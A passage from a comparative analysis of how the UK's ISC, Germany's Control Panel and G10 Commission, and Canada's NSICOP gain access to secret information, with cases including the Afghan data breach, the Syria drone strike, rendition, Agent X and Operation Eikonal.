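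A better argument for the government would have been that the breach was largely outside the committee's remit. The team that lost the data handled resettlement and was not part of any of the eight organisations that the ISC oversees. On a narrow reading, the promise to keep the committee "fully and promptly informed" about intelligence did not cover a spreadsheet of visa-seekers. But the data identified MI6 personnel, and the case for secrecy rested on intelligence assessments, some of them by bodies on the ISC's list. Still, an overseer may not hear about secret action that falls outside its remit.

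The dissolution of Parliament also partly explains why the ISC was not told. There was no committee when the Court of Appeal ruled in June 2024, and it did not return until 16 December, so it could not have been briefed for roughly six and a half months. But nine cleared members were available for about nine months before the dissolution and seven after the committee's return, and nobody briefed them in either period.

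If the ISC had seen the papers in late 2023, it could not have lifted the order, but it might have pressed for a review like Rimmer's a year earlier. The committee routinely reads intelligence assessments and asks whether they support a policy. Rimmer's review did much the same thing and undid the case for secrecy within months. The committee might instead have agreed with ministers, as the Court of Appeal did, but the government would still have had to defend its reasoning to somebody other than a judge.

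Beamish, who has served on the committee for years, said that nothing like this had happened before in his experience. His surprise seems genuine, but he can know only of the omissions that later came out.

### What the inquiries found

The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine public spending with the help of the National Audit Office, gave the first parliamentary verdict in November 2025. According to Beyond the Vote's *Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), the committee found that the ministry had improperly withheld information from Parliament and the auditors for two years. The committee also counted 49 later data breaches and concluded that the ministry "fell below the standards that the public and Parliament should expect" (quoted by EIN). By June 2025, 3,383 people had arrived in Britain through the secret route.

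The same inquiry heard that the government was considering a new parliamentary committee for the more sensitive parts of defence, including nuclear weapons. WiredGov reported that MPs thought this was moving far too slowly. Such a committee could have closed the remit gap in the Afghan case. But unless the law also required ministers to inform it, it would have struggled, like the ISC, to know when to ask.

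The Defence Committee published *Shifting heaven and earth?* on 30 July 2026. The committee called the breach a foreseeable systemic failure and accepted that a short period of secrecy might have been justified. But in a passage quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*, it said the injunction "made ordinary political accountability for the response largely impossible for nearly two years". By the time Parliament could question the decisions, many of the ministers who had made them had left office. The MPs also thought the government should have reassessed the risk to Afghans much sooner. They did not treat Rimmer's answer as final, having heard evidence he had been unable to gather while working in secret that the Taliban were still targeting people with British connections.

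The committee wanted the government to publish principles for any future injunction of this kind. According to AfghanEvac's summary, these would include regular reassessment, outside challenge at the earliest safe stage and "minimum expectations for parliamentary notification". The ministry replied that it was learning lessons, but the reforms it listed did not cover what it tells Parliament. They were better data protection, casework and programme management, according to Markson (2026), in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*.

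The recommendation is sensible but covers an unusual case. The government needed an injunction only because journalists and campaigners already knew the secret, and the injunction brought in judges, one of whom apparently thought of the ISC. A rule tied to injunctions would miss secrets that stay entirely inside the government, because ministers do not need an injunction to keep them and no judge gets the chance to ask whether Parliament knows.

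The Intelligence and Security Committee announced its own inquiry on 21 July 2025, into the intelligence community's role in the data loss. Healey instructed his department to support it fully. The committee's website still listed the inquiry as current in March 2026, and no report appears in the public record since. The committee's most recent annual report covers events only up to March 2025, four months before it learned of the breach.

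### Germany and the origin of Covid-19

The German government has a firmer duty to inform its overseers, but it too has kept silent for long periods. In March 2025 the newspapers *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Die Zeit* revealed that the BND, the foreign intelligence service, had investigated the origin of the coronavirus in 2020. It had put the likelihood that the pandemic began with an accident at a laboratory in Wuhan at 80 per cent or more. The Chancellery knew of the assessment and kept it secret under two chancellors.

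The government had reportedly not told the Control Panel. The panel meets in secret, so outsiders cannot check this against its minutes. If the reports are right, the panel went almost five years without hearing the foreign intelligence service's view of the most disruptive event of the period.

Whether this broke the law depends on how one reads section 4. The Act's first example of something to report is a significant change in the assessment of external security, and an intelligence service's belief that a foreign laboratory had probably caused a pandemic looks very much like one. The government could reply that an analysis is not an "event", that the BND's conclusion was a probability and not a finding, and that other services disagreed or were less sure. There were also good reasons for discretion, including the BND's sources and Germany's relations with China, but they do not explain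 why the panel could not be told, since it exists to receive information too delicate for the public.

Unlike in the British case, no court order was in force, the BND was plainly within the panel's remit, and a statute set out the duty to inform the panel, with examples. But the people holding the document still decided whether that duty applied, and the panel could not challenge their decision in court until it knew about the matter.

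### Insiders as a second source

The people most likely to know about a government's secret actions are its own staff. In Germany, section 8 of the Control Panel Act allows members of the intelligence services to take official matters and internal abuses to the panel without going through their superiors. Their employer may not discipline or disadvantage them for doing so. They may not use this route for their own benefit or on behalf of colleagues, which excludes disputes over promotion and pay.

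The protection has a weak point, because the panel sends each submission to the government for comment. The panel may reveal the sender's name only as far as the investigation requires, but in a small unit the subject of a complaint can still work out who wrote it. Few officials would have known about the Wuhan assessment, so anyone who reported it would have faced this risk. Even so, an official could have lawfully used this route to tell the panel what the government had not.

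A British official in the same position would have to take legal advice, because members of the intelligence services commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 if they disclose information about their work without lawful authority. In 2002 the House of Lords held, in the case of the former MI5 officer David Shayler, that the Act allows no defence of acting in the public interest. The usual employment protections for whistleblowers do not cover staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. They can speak to an independent staff counsellor or go to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a disclosure made for the purposes of the commissioner's work breaches no duty of secrecy.

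The 2013 Act has no matching clause for the ISC. An official who confided in the committee's nine members could argue that the disclosure was harmless, or even authorised, because they are themselves bound by the Official Secrets Act, but would risk prosecution. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 2020 that Parliament create a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to receive officials' concerns. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older espionage laws but left the 1989 offences unchanged. One sentence in a future Act could give the ISC the same gateway that the surveillance commissioner already has, and it is hard to see a good reason to omit it.

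Canada has a public interest defence for officials who are permanently bound to secrecy, but the steps it requires do not include telling NSICOP, the committee of parliamentarians. Officials must first take their concern to the head of their organisation or the deputy attorney general. If they get no response within a reasonable time, they must go to NSIRA. They may claim the defence for disclosing the information more widely only if NSIRA also fails to respond within a reasonable time. These steps are not required when disclosure is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

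The Canadian defence also covers only disclosures that reveal a crime committed by somebody acting in an official capacity. Secret programmes often go wrong without anybody committing a crime. Ministers had approved the Afghan route and the courts had protected it. According to the MPs who examined it, its faults were weak governance, unreliable costings and a threat assessment that the government revisited too late. A Canadian official who spotted the same faults in a secret programme could not rely on the defence, whereas a member of a German intelligence service could write to the Control Panel about them.

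## Access to documents and witnesses, and the power to refuse

An oversight body that knows about a secret operation still needs evidence of what happened, and the government usually holds nearly all of it. Officials can hand over the original documents, write a summary, give an oral briefing or let the people involved answer questions. A summary puts the fewest secrets at risk, but it contains only what its author chose to include.

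All three countries give their oversight bodies a general right to information, with listed exceptions. The exceptions matter more than the right because governments rarely resist requests for harmless material.

### The two British grounds for refusal

Schedule 1 to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* governs the ISC's access. When the committee asks MI5, MI6 or GCHQ for information, the head of the agency must either supply it or reply that a Secretary of State has decided against disclosure. Ministers must respond in the same way to requests for information from their departments. Under the 1994 law, agency heads could refuse on their own authority, so the 2013 reform at least made a politician responsible for each refusal.

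The right covers a particular operation only if the Prime Minister has agreed that the committee may examine it, or has asked it to.

A UK minister can refuse to give information to the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) on either of two grounds. The first applies when the information is "sensitive" and the minister considers that national security requires withholding it. Sensitive information includes details of sources, methods and particular operations, as well as material from a foreign government that does not consent to its disclosure. Much of what the ISC reads would meet that definition, so the national security test is the main limit on ministers.

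The second ground lets a minister withhold anything that it would be proper to withhold from an ordinary departmental select committee, for reasons that need not concern national security. In deciding what is proper, the minister must have regard to the Osmotherly Rules, the government's guidance on how civil servants give evidence to select committees. The rules, named after the official who wrote the 1980 version, treat civil servants as speaking for their ministers and protect their advice to ministers.

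The House of Commons has never approved the Osmotherly Rules. Select committees regard them as the government's instructions to its own staff, and can ask the House to back a demand for papers that the rules would withhold. The ISC is in a weaker position because the statute that created its powers also requires ministers to "have regard" to the rules. They were written for committees without security clearance, but the ISC, which has clearance, is the only committee against which they have statutory force. Ministers may still disclose more than the rules recommend, but the ISC cannot dismiss the rules as an internal document.

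The Act does not require a minister to give reasons for either kind of refusal, provides no appeal, and does not give the ISC power to compel witnesses. The Memorandum of Understanding refers to evidence from "senior officials", and that wording later determined the outcome of an inquiry.

### Files, premises and staff in Germany

Section 5 of Germany's Control Panel Act allows the panel to demand files, in the original if necessary, and stored data from the government and the intelligence services. The panel may also enter any of the services' premises. After informing the government, it may question the services' staff, members of the government and employees of other federal authorities, all of whom must answer fully and truthfully. The government must comply with the panel's requests without delay.

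Junior officers are not exempt from questioning because of their rank. The right to original documents is also valuable because members can see notes in the margin, earlier drafts and gaps in the page numbers.

Section 6, however, limits the government's duties to material that the German services are entitled to dispose of. This brings in the third-party rule, under which a service passes on foreign intelligence only with the consent of the service that supplied it. If an ally objects, the panel can have no right to the material at all.

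The government may also refuse for compelling reasons of access to intelligence, chiefly to protect sources and methods, or to protect the personal rights of third parties. The last ground for refusal is the "core area of executive responsibility", a Federal Constitutional Court doctrine that protects the government's internal deliberations, including cabinet discussions and the preparation of decisions. This protection is strongest while a decision is pending. Once the government has decided, parliament has a stronger claim to know how it reached its decision, though the doctrine can still cover some of the papers.

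If the government refuses on any of these discretionary grounds, it must explain the refusal to the panel, which can take a dispute to the Constitutional Court by the usual two-thirds vote.

The G10 Act gives the G10 Commission its own right to inspect all documents, data and software connected with an interception, and to enter the services' offices at any time. The Act lists no exceptions, but the right to inspect covers only material connected with the interceptions that the commission oversees.

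### Canada's exclusions

Section 13 of the NSICOP Act entitles the committee to any information under a department's control that relates to its mandate, even if another Act would forbid disclosure. This includes legal advice, which governments are often reluctant to disclose.

Section 14 removes four categories completely:

- Cabinet confidences;
- protected information about people in the witness protection programme;
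- the identities of confidential sources, and information from which somebody could infer them;
- information relating directly to a current police investigation that may lead to a prosecution.

No minister has to decide that disclosure would do harm in the particular case. It is enough that the document belongs to a category.

Cabinet confidence is the widest of the four. The Canada Evidence Act defines it to include proposals to Cabinet, records of its discussions, communications between ministers about its business, and briefings that prepare ministers for it. The protection generally lasts for 20 years. Background papers lose it sooner if ministers announce the decision, but papers showing who argued for what generally stay closed for the full period.

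Under section 16, a minister may also refuse to give the committee information if it is "special operational information" and the minister believes that providing it would injure national security. This legal category includes covert methods, the targets of secret investigations and military plans. The minister must give the committee reasons, and NSICOP's annual report must include the number of times ministers used the power. The committee cannot challenge a refusal in court, just as it cannot challenge a minister's decision to block a review.

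| Overseer | What it may demand | What the government may withhold | Reasons for a discretionary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC | Information from the agencies and government departments | Sensitive information, on national security grounds; anything a minister could properly keep from a select committee | Not required |
| Control Panel | Files, data, entry to premises and answers from staff | Material that the services may not pass on; material affecting access to intelligence, personal rights or the core area of executive responsibility | Required |
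| NSICOP | Any departmental information related to its mandate | Four excluded categories; special operational information that would injure national security | Required |

Germany's rules best equip the panel to check an official account, because its members can visit the agency's offices, read the file and question the person who wrote it. Canada has the clearest procedure for a ministerial refusal, but that procedure does not apply to the section 14 exclusions. Britain's Act gives the ISC the least information about why it has been refused. In the best-known British cases, ministers did not need to use the veto.

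### The drone strike in Syria

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, near Raqqa in Syria. The United Kingdom had not previously used a drone to kill a terrorist suspect outside a military campaign. The strike also killed two men travelling with him in a vehicle, one of them British. The government justified the strike as self-defence against an imminent armed attack.

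The ISC wanted to examine the intelligence about Khan and how ministers had used it. David Cameron, then Prime Minister, replied that the strike was part of a continuing operation and so fell outside the committee's normal remit. He used his discretion to ask the committee to investigate, but limited the inquiry to the threat Khan posed.

According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017), members heard from the agencies and the Deputy National Security Adviser in January 2016. They received two MI5 assessments of Khan and 25 of the intelligence reports behind them. They also asked for officials' submissions to ministers, especially one sent to the Foreign Secretary on 1 April 2015. The National Security Secretariat consulted Cameron and refused in July 2016, on the grounds that the submissions added nothing about the threat from Khan and were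 therefore outside the inquiry's scope.

The government withheld the document without using its veto, and did not argue that nine cleared legislators would endanger national security by reading it. The committee needed the Prime Minister's invitation to investigate, so he could set the terms of the inquiry, and his officials could then treat a request for the central document as outside those terms. The government used the same argument to withhold material on targeting procedures and the risk to bystanders.

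The committee had no doubt that Khan posed a very serious threat, because it had read the reports on his efforts to recruit attackers and supply them with bomb-making instructions. But it could not assess how ministers had decided that this amounted to an armed attack, and it could only speculate about how they had judged that an attack was imminent.

The papers the committee received show why it wanted the others. In March 2015, government analysts had advised that killing both Khan and his associate Junaid Hussain would significantly disrupt their plotting, but that killing only one would not. The July assessment covered the effect of killing Khan alone and no longer linked it to killing Hussain. Nobody explained the change to the committee. An American strike killed Hussain three days after Khan's death, which may be part of the explanation. A summary of the final case for the strike on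 Khan could easily have left out the March advice.

Officials assured the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) that the March assessment contained all the information in the April submission. That may well have been true, but a submission also shows which facts its author put first, what alternatives the minister had and how plainly the author stated the doubts. A threat assessment may include none of this. The statute gives the ISC a right to "information", which made it easier for officials to argue that one document could substitute for another. The ISC replied that "oversight and scrutiny depend on primary evidence", and that without the submission it could not assure Parliament that it had the full facts.

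### The rendition inquiry

The committee had far more documents for an inquiry into the treatment of detainees, begun the year before the drone strike, but could not question the people who had written them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British intelligence officers and military personnel took part in an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 interviews of detainees, mostly held by the United States in Afghanistan, Iraq and Guantánamo Bay. Some detainees were victims of rendition, the transfer of prisoners between countries outside normal legal procedures.

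The Intelligence and Security Committee reported on the treatment of detainees in 2005 and on rendition in 2007, but new information came to light after both reports. A judge-led inquiry closed early because of police investigations, and in 2013 the government asked the committee to continue the work. The committee's *Detainee Mistreatment and Rendition* (2018) drew on 40,000 documents and 50 hours of oral evidence.

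By July 2016 members had questioned the heads of the agencies, who had not been involved in the events and knew about them only from their predecessors' records. The committee therefore asked to interview 23 people from MI6, and planned to ask for a similar number from MI5. The government answered in September that the committee could not take evidence from anybody who had been junior at the time of the events. It relied on the Memorandum's reference to "senior officials", although many of the 23 had since become senior and the Cabinet Secretary had written in 2013 that the committee could hear from "other officials" in the agencies.

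In January 2017 Theresa May, who had succeeded Cameron, also ruled out officers who had been involved in civil or criminal proceedings, citing uncertainty about their legal protection. Together the two restrictions excluded 19 of the 23. The remaining four could not discuss specific operations or fill gaps in the timeline, and the committee could not quote them. It asked May in March 2017 to reconsider, received no answer and ended the inquiry.

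Junior staff had some claim to protection. They had worked under great pressure with little guidance, and the police had investigated some of their colleagues. A politician looking for someone to blame could badly harm a person who cannot reply in public. But the 2013 Act already bars the use of a witness's evidence to the ISC in civil or disciplinary proceedings, or against that witness in criminal ones. The committee pointed out that the government had thought this sufficient when it put the bill through Parliament. Private hearings and anonymity in the report would have met most of the remaining concern.

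May also argued that a parliamentary committee should not take formal evidence from staff who had been junior at the time. The ISC replied that it was not a select committee and had deliberately been given stronger powers. This fairly describes why Parliament created it, but the government was relying on the same select committee conventions that the 2013 Act had included in the rules on information.

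The Intelligence and Security Committee was still able to identify from the documents 232 cases in which British personnel appeared to have continued supplying questions or intelligence to foreign services after they knew or suspected that a detainee was being mistreated, or should have suspected it. In another 198 cases they received intelligence from detainees in similar circumstances. MI5 or MI6 paid, or offered to pay, towards three rendition operations. The committee found no evidence that British intelligence personnel had physically mistreated detainees themselves, and no "smoking gun" for a policy of ignoring American abuse.

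The committee stressed that these numbers are provisional. Its count of 232 combines cases where officers knew of mistreatment with cases where members thought the officers should have suspected it. The difference matters in judging the officers, but it often cannot be established from the files because people do not always write down what they suspect. The 19 excluded witnesses were among the few who could have explained what they understood at the time. Excluding them may have protected some of them from criticism, but it also left the committee's harsher interpretation unanswered.

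### The American search terms in Germany

Germany's main dispute over access concerned material from an ally. Under a 2002 agreement, the BND shared the work of a listening station at Bad Aibling in Bavaria with the US National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA supplied search terms called selectors, such as telephone numbers and email addresses. The BND was supposed to remove those that targeted Germans or harmed German interests, search the communications it intercepted for the rest, and pass the results to the NSA.

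In April 2015 it emerged that the filtering had failed for years. Some of the American selectors had targeted European governments and companies. The BND had rejected about 40,000 selectors in all, many only after they had been in use. The list of rejected selectors was the best available evidence of what the United States had tried to do with German help.

A Bundestag committee of inquiry was already investigating the NSA's activities and demanded the list. German committees of inquiry have a constitutional right to take evidence, which gives them stronger formal powers than the Control Panel. The government refused because the United States had not agreed to disclosure. Instead, it appointed Kurt Graulich, a retired federal judge, to read the list and report to the committee. He concluded in October 2015 that the NSA had broken the agreement by targeting European institutions. The opposition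 objected that members were learning about the evidence through someone the government had appointed.

The Greens and the Left Party took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court and lost in October 2016. The judges accepted that the committee's right to evidence covered the selectors in principle, but held that the committee was a third party under the third-party rule. They decided that the government's interest in working with foreign services outweighed the committee's right, because this cooperation could suffer if Germany broke a promise of confidentiality. This was especially so because the government had given the committee much information by other means, including Graulich's report.

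The G10 Commission wanted the list for a different reason. It has to approve interceptions that affect people protected by Article 10, and without knowing the American selectors, it could not tell whether they had led to interceptions it had not approved. Its case failed in September 2016 without a ruling on that question. The court held that the commission could not bring this type of action, which is reserved for the highest federal bodies and others to which the constitution or their rules of procedure give rights of their own. The commission was neither part of the Bundestag nor a court. It therefore could not use this route to enforce its right to inspect interception files, which was the broadest of any body.

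The Control Panel had better access to selectors that the BND had chosen itself, since no foreign service could object. A task force of its members examined the BND's records on around 3,300 targets connected with European Union or NATO countries. In a public assessment in July 2016, the panel found that the service had spied on some of them without adequate justification. The other investigation concerned similar activity by the same service in the same years, but members had to rely on Graulich's account of the evidence because a foreign service had written the list of selectors.

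The court's reasoning has a weakness, because it lets two governments hide an activity from parliament by agreeing to keep it secret. A service can therefore make scrutiny less likely by working with a partner that insists on secrecy. The Constitutional Court later took a stricter view of this risk, holding in May 2020 that the third-party rule must not obstruct independent legal control of the BND's foreign surveillance, and that the control body should be set up so that partner services do not regard it as a third party. The ruling led to the Independent Control Council but helped members of the Bundestag less, since the Control Panel Act still contained the limit on foreign material.

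### Cabinet papers in Canada

NSICOP's difficulties have mostly been with departments. In its annual report for 2021, the committee complained that some departments had refused information, or supplied only part of it, for reasons not found in the Act. It raised the problem again in later annual reports, and objected in particular to how broadly departments applied the exclusion for Cabinet confidences. The official count of refusals covers only formal decisions by ministers under section 16, so it can stay at zero even when departments are slow, selective or mistaken about the law.

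The largest dispute concerned the committee's review of foreign interference in Canadian politics, published in June 2024. Members received more than 4,000 documents, totalling about 33,000 pages. Departments withheld or redacted roughly a thousand documents as Cabinet confidences.

The committee criticised the government for responding too slowly to a threat that its intelligence services had described for years. The missing papers might have shown whether officials were at fault for never giving ministers a proper proposal, or ministers for discussing one and putting it off. An overseer restricted to departmental files can establish what the intelligence services knew, but will find it much harder to establish what the government did with that knowledge.

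The exclusion is also not absolute, because the government can waive the secrecy of its own deliberations. In 2023 it let David Johnston, a former governor general whom it had appointed to examine foreign interference, read Cabinet papers. It then offered the papers he had seen to the two review bodies, NSICOP and NSIRA. NSIRA's members replied that they needed all the relevant Cabinet papers, since a selection made for someone else could compromise the independence of their review. If Johnston could read such papers without harming Cabinet government, it is hard to see why a committee whose members hold security clearances and are bound to secrecy for life could not.

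### The case for refusing

The best general argument for withholding papers is that ministers need candid advice. An official who expects political opponents to read a submission may leave out awkward doubts or raise them with the minister only in conversation, so the overseer would receive a complete file containing less candid advice. This harm is real, particularly while a decision is pending, and it explains why Germany protects the core area and Canada protects its Cabinet papers.

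The argument that disclosure discourages candid advice loses force once the decision is made and the readers are bound to secrecy. Officials already know that a court or public inquiry may read their advice. The Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, published many sensitive documents from the highest level of the British government. Officials should not hide doubts from a minister because nine security-cleared legislators might read about them years later, and the prospect of a reader may also encourage them to record those doubts properly. A rule that protects deliberations only until the decision is made, as German doctrine partly does, seems better than Canada's twenty-year protection.

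The argument that disclosure would damage allies' trust is harder to dismiss. A country that receives much of its intelligence from the United States cannot tell Washington how to treat the material, and an ally that feels exposed can send less without announcing it, so outsiders cannot measure the damage. But allies mainly fear publication or a leak. A government can ask them in advance to treat a cleared oversight body as part of the receiving state. It can also be required to show that it asked for consent and was refused, rather than assuming it would be.

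Protecting sources justifies withholding their names in nearly every case. An overseer can usually judge whether an agency handled an informant lawfully without knowing who the informant is. Canada's exclusion goes further and covers anything that somebody could use to infer an identity, which in a small operation may be most of the file. Removing the name and letting the overseer challenge the other deletions would protect the person with less harm to oversight.

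The ISC's complaint from the Syria inquiry still holds despite these arguments. The public cannot see the evidence, so it relies on the overseer to say whether the government's account is true. An overseer who has read only that account can confirm that it is coherent, but not that it is true. Ministers may still have good reasons to withhold a document, but they cannot then cite the overseer's approval as independent support for what the document contains.

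### MI5's false account of Agent X

In a recent British case, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) accepted MI5's word, although its inspectors can examine MI5's files directly. The case concerned Agent X, a violent neo-Nazi who informed on extremists for MI5. In 2020 an MI5 officer told a BBC journalist that X was an agent, to try to stop a story about him. This broke MI5's policy of neither confirming nor denying who its agents are.

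When the government went to court in 2022 to stop the BBC from identifying X, an MI5 witness said the agency had kept to the policy. MI5 repeated this in a case brought by X's former partner, known as Beth, who said he had abused her. The secrecy kept important evidence from her. The High Court later found that the false statement had misled it in two sets of proceedings and had also misled the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies.

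IPCO had come close to exposing the falsehood much earlier. According to IPCO (2025), its inspectors reviewed the case in August 2022 and concluded from MI5's papers that the agency had disclosed X's role. MI5 received the draft report for fact-checking in February 2023 and firmly denied the disclosure. In December the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, asked for records from the time to support the denial. MI5 had none, but it sent IPCO assurances and copies of the evidence it had given the High Court, and IPCO removed the correct finding from its report.

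The court evidence could not corroborate MI5's denial because it only repeated that denial. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* also found that the final report claimed the journalist's witness statement confirmed there had been no disclosure. The statement contained no such confirmation, and IPCO accepted that the line was its own interpretation. In its defence, IPCO pointed out that it had kept and strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping, and that it considered the missing records a serious failing whether or not the disclosure had taken place.

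The truth came out only after the BBC challenged MI5's evidence in late 2024. MI5 apologised to the court, and the Prime Minister directed the commissioner to investigate. IPCO's *Agent X Investigation* (2026) records that Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, led the work.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's report of July 2026 found serious and systemic failures. The officer who made the disclosure knew throughout what he had done and did not report it, and others in MI5 also knew. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the agent's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry. MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to its witness statements understood the duty to be candid with the court. Lawless's *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reports that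 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised "urgent action" to strengthen oversight of MI5. In November the High Court decided against contempt proceedings but left open the possibility of criminal charges if the police found enough evidence, according to Reuters' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026).

The case supports the demand for original papers, because the inspectors used them to reach the right answer, while three sets of proceedings reached the wrong one by relying on MI5's account. It also shows that access is not enough if the overseer then trusts a confident denial over the file. When an agency contradicts its own records and cannot produce others to support its denial, the overseer should keep its finding and publish the denial alongside it.

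A parliamentary committee would have found the error harder to catch. The ISC does not routinely inspect agents' files, and it would probably have asked the head of MI5, which was giving everybody else the same wrong answer. The Control Panel could have sent somebody to read the file and question the officer, unless the government invoked the protection of sources. NSICOP could have asked for the records, but the Canadian exclusion for anything that might identify a source could have blocked access to most of them.

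## Approval before the act: the G10 Commission and its planned replacement

The G10 Commission is the only one of the four bodies that can stop an action. In Britain and Canada, judges outside the parliamentary committees hold that power. The commission rules on every interception order, whether or not anybody complains (Bundestag, *G 10-Kommission*, 2025). It must do so because the people it protects do not know that the order exists.

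### One order from application to notice

Suppose the domestic service suspects an engineer at an arms company of passing designs to a foreign power. The head of the service, or a deputy, applies in writing to the Federal Interior Ministry for permission to tap the engineer's phone. The application must show facts that point to a serious offence listed in the G10 Act, such as treason or terrorism, and that other ways of investigating would be hopeless or much more difficult. If the ministry agrees, it issues an order for up to three months, which it can renew for three months at a time.

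The service normally cannot start listening until the ministry has put the order before the commission, which meets at least once a month. Because the commission judges necessity as well as lawfulness, it can reject a lawful order that would achieve little. If it does, the ministry must revoke the order immediately, and no minister can overrule the decision.

When waiting for the commission's next session would be dangerous, for example because a suspect is meeting a contact the next day, the ministry can let the interception begin and seek approval afterwards. If the commission refuses, the interception must end, but by then the service has already heard the calls. Under the urgent procedure, the commission therefore carries out a quick review after the fact instead of giving prior approval, so how often the ministry uses it matters a good deal.

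Once the interception ends, the service must tell the person whose communications it intercepted. It can delay this for as long as telling them would endanger the purpose of the operation or harm the country. After twelve months, any further delay needs the commission's consent, and the commission decides how long it may last. After five years, the commission can rule unanimously that the person need never be told, if the reasons for secrecy will almost certainly persist.

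The engineer cannot challenge the tap in court before being notified, so when the commission decides whether to give notice, it also decides whether a judge can ever review its own approval of the tap.

The G10 Act also allows strategic surveillance, which doesn't require a suspect. The BND runs search terms over part of the communications traffic between Germany and other countries to look for signs of terrorism, arms smuggling, cyberattacks and similar dangers. The Control Panel must consent to the choice of routes, and the commission then rules on the order and its search terms. The order may cover no more than a fifth of the capacity of those routes. Judging the design of a search is a more technical task for the commission than deciding whether there is enough evidence against a single suspect.

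### Five volunteers and their workload

At least three of the commission's five members, and three of the five deputies, must be qualified to serve as judges. In Germany this means they have passed both state law examinations, but they need not have worked as judges. Members hold this unpaid public office alongside their usual work.

The three federal services carried out 147 interceptions of individuals with the commission's approval in the first half of 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Beschränkung des Fernmeldegeheimnisses* (2026). The Bundestag released the figure in October 2026, more than two years after the period it covers. Such figures reach the public slowly, through the Control Panel's yearly report to the Bundestag on the number and type of interceptions and the grounds for them.

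Even so, the number gives a rough idea of the workload. If each interception needed one decision in that half-year, the commission had about 25 to make at each monthly meeting. A meeting that lasted a full working day would have allowed about twenty minutes for each, with no time left for delayed notices, complaints or strategic surveillance. That may be plenty for renewing a tap that has already produced evidence of spying, but it is not long for a new file whose weak points the reader has to find alone.

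The reader has to find them alone because the commission hears only from the government. Nobody speaks for the engineer, who might have an innocent explanation for every suspicious fact in the file. A German judge who authorises a police wiretap also hears only one side, but police cases often end in a trial, where a defence lawyer can challenge the evidence. Most intelligence investigations never reach a courtroom. A security-cleared advocate who argued against each application would help most with the hard cases, though this would take time and give one more person access to secret information.

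The third weakness, which is harder to fix, is that the commission starts from an application the service writes. Although the commission has the right to inspect the files, its members can test what is in the application but are much less likely to notice what the service left out.

### Compliance or deference

The figure of 147 counts only approvals, so it does not show how often the commission refuses. Bodies of this kind usually refuse few applications. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance turned down 11 of almost 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics have called it a rubber stamp.

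A low refusal rate is consistent with two explanations. The services may know what the commission will accept and submit nothing else, in which case the commission works mainly by deterrence. Or the commission's members, who are busy volunteers, may sign because they trust experienced officials.

The best way to distinguish them is to count outcomes short of refusal, such as changes and withdrawals. When the presiding judge of the American court did this for three months of 2013, he found that about 24 per cent of applications had changed substantially after the court's questions. A court that approved applications automatically would have produced a figure close to zero, though 24 per cent does not prove that the court was strict enough. Without revealing any target, the Control Panel could publish the same count for Germany, along with the numbers of applications that a service withdrew,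 that the commission shortened or narrowed, and that began under the urgent procedure.

A more demanding test would be to give a sample of approved files to a second group of reviewers without telling them the commission's decision. If the reviewers would have refused many of the applications, the commission has been too trusting. It would also help to know how many interceptions did not confirm the suspicion. A few failures are normal, because services use interception to investigate people they are not yet sure about. But if nearly all the interceptions found nothing, the facts in the applications were probably weaker than they looked.

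These tests all take the application as complete. They would not have caught the best-known misuse of the commission's approval.

### Operation Eikonal

From 2004 to 2008, in an operation called Eikonal, the BND tapped Deutsche Telekom cables in Frankfurt, one of Europe's main hubs for international communications, and worked with the NSA to search the traffic. The operation came out of the same 2002 agreement as the joint listening station at Bad Aibling. The NSA had equipment and search terms, and Deutsche Telekom was within the BND's jurisdiction.

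The two services mainly wanted transit traffic, the calls and messages that passed through Frankfurt on their way from one foreign country to another. The BND held that Article 10 did not protect foreigners abroad and that it therefore needed nobody's approval to collect this traffic. Telekom was less sure. It first gave the BND access to older telephone lines based on an assurance from the Chancellery, but for internet traffic it wanted the protection of a G10 order.

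The BND obtained a G10 order authorising strategic surveillance of communications between Germany and other countries, a lawful purpose that the commission dealt with regularly. But a cable tap copies all the traffic on the cable, so once Telekom had connected the BND, the service could also take foreign transit traffic and search it with American selectors. Members of the Bundestag's later inquiry into the NSA called the order a door-opener.

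The commission did not know about this use of its order, or about the NSA's part in the operation. It had ruled on a request to look for dangers in German international traffic, and it had no reason to ask whether the access had another purpose. The BND also had to filter out the communications of Germans, which the commission existed to protect, before anything went to the Americans. BND staff recorded that the filters did not work perfectly.

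BND officials defended the arrangement by arguing that the law gave the commission no authority over foreign traffic, so they had nothing to tell it. They also did use the order for its stated purpose. Their defence is consistent if one accepts the premise about Article 10, but it does not explain why the commission should accept knowing only part of what its approval allowed. Telekom opened the cable because it trusted the commission's judgement, but the commission had never assessed the operation that Telekom was making possible.

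To prevent Eikonal, the commission needed to know what else the requested access would allow. Refusing more orders would not have helped, because the request before it was reasonable. Applications could be required to list every use the service intends to make of a connection, including uses it believes need no approval, and every partner who will receive data from it. The approval could then lapse if the list was incomplete. Inspectors with technical training could also visit the site and compare the data taken from the cable with what the order allows. The commission had the legal right to do this, but its members worked part-time and had many files to review each month, so they were unlikely to try.

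### The rulings of 2020 and 2024

Eikonal relied on a gap in the law that the Bundestag did not close for another twelve years. In 2016 it passed rules for the BND's surveillance of foreigners abroad and created a small panel to oversee this surveillance. The Humanistische Union complained that most of it would still escape effective legal control, because the government did not have to report enough to the panel and the panel could not check how the BND carried out its orders.

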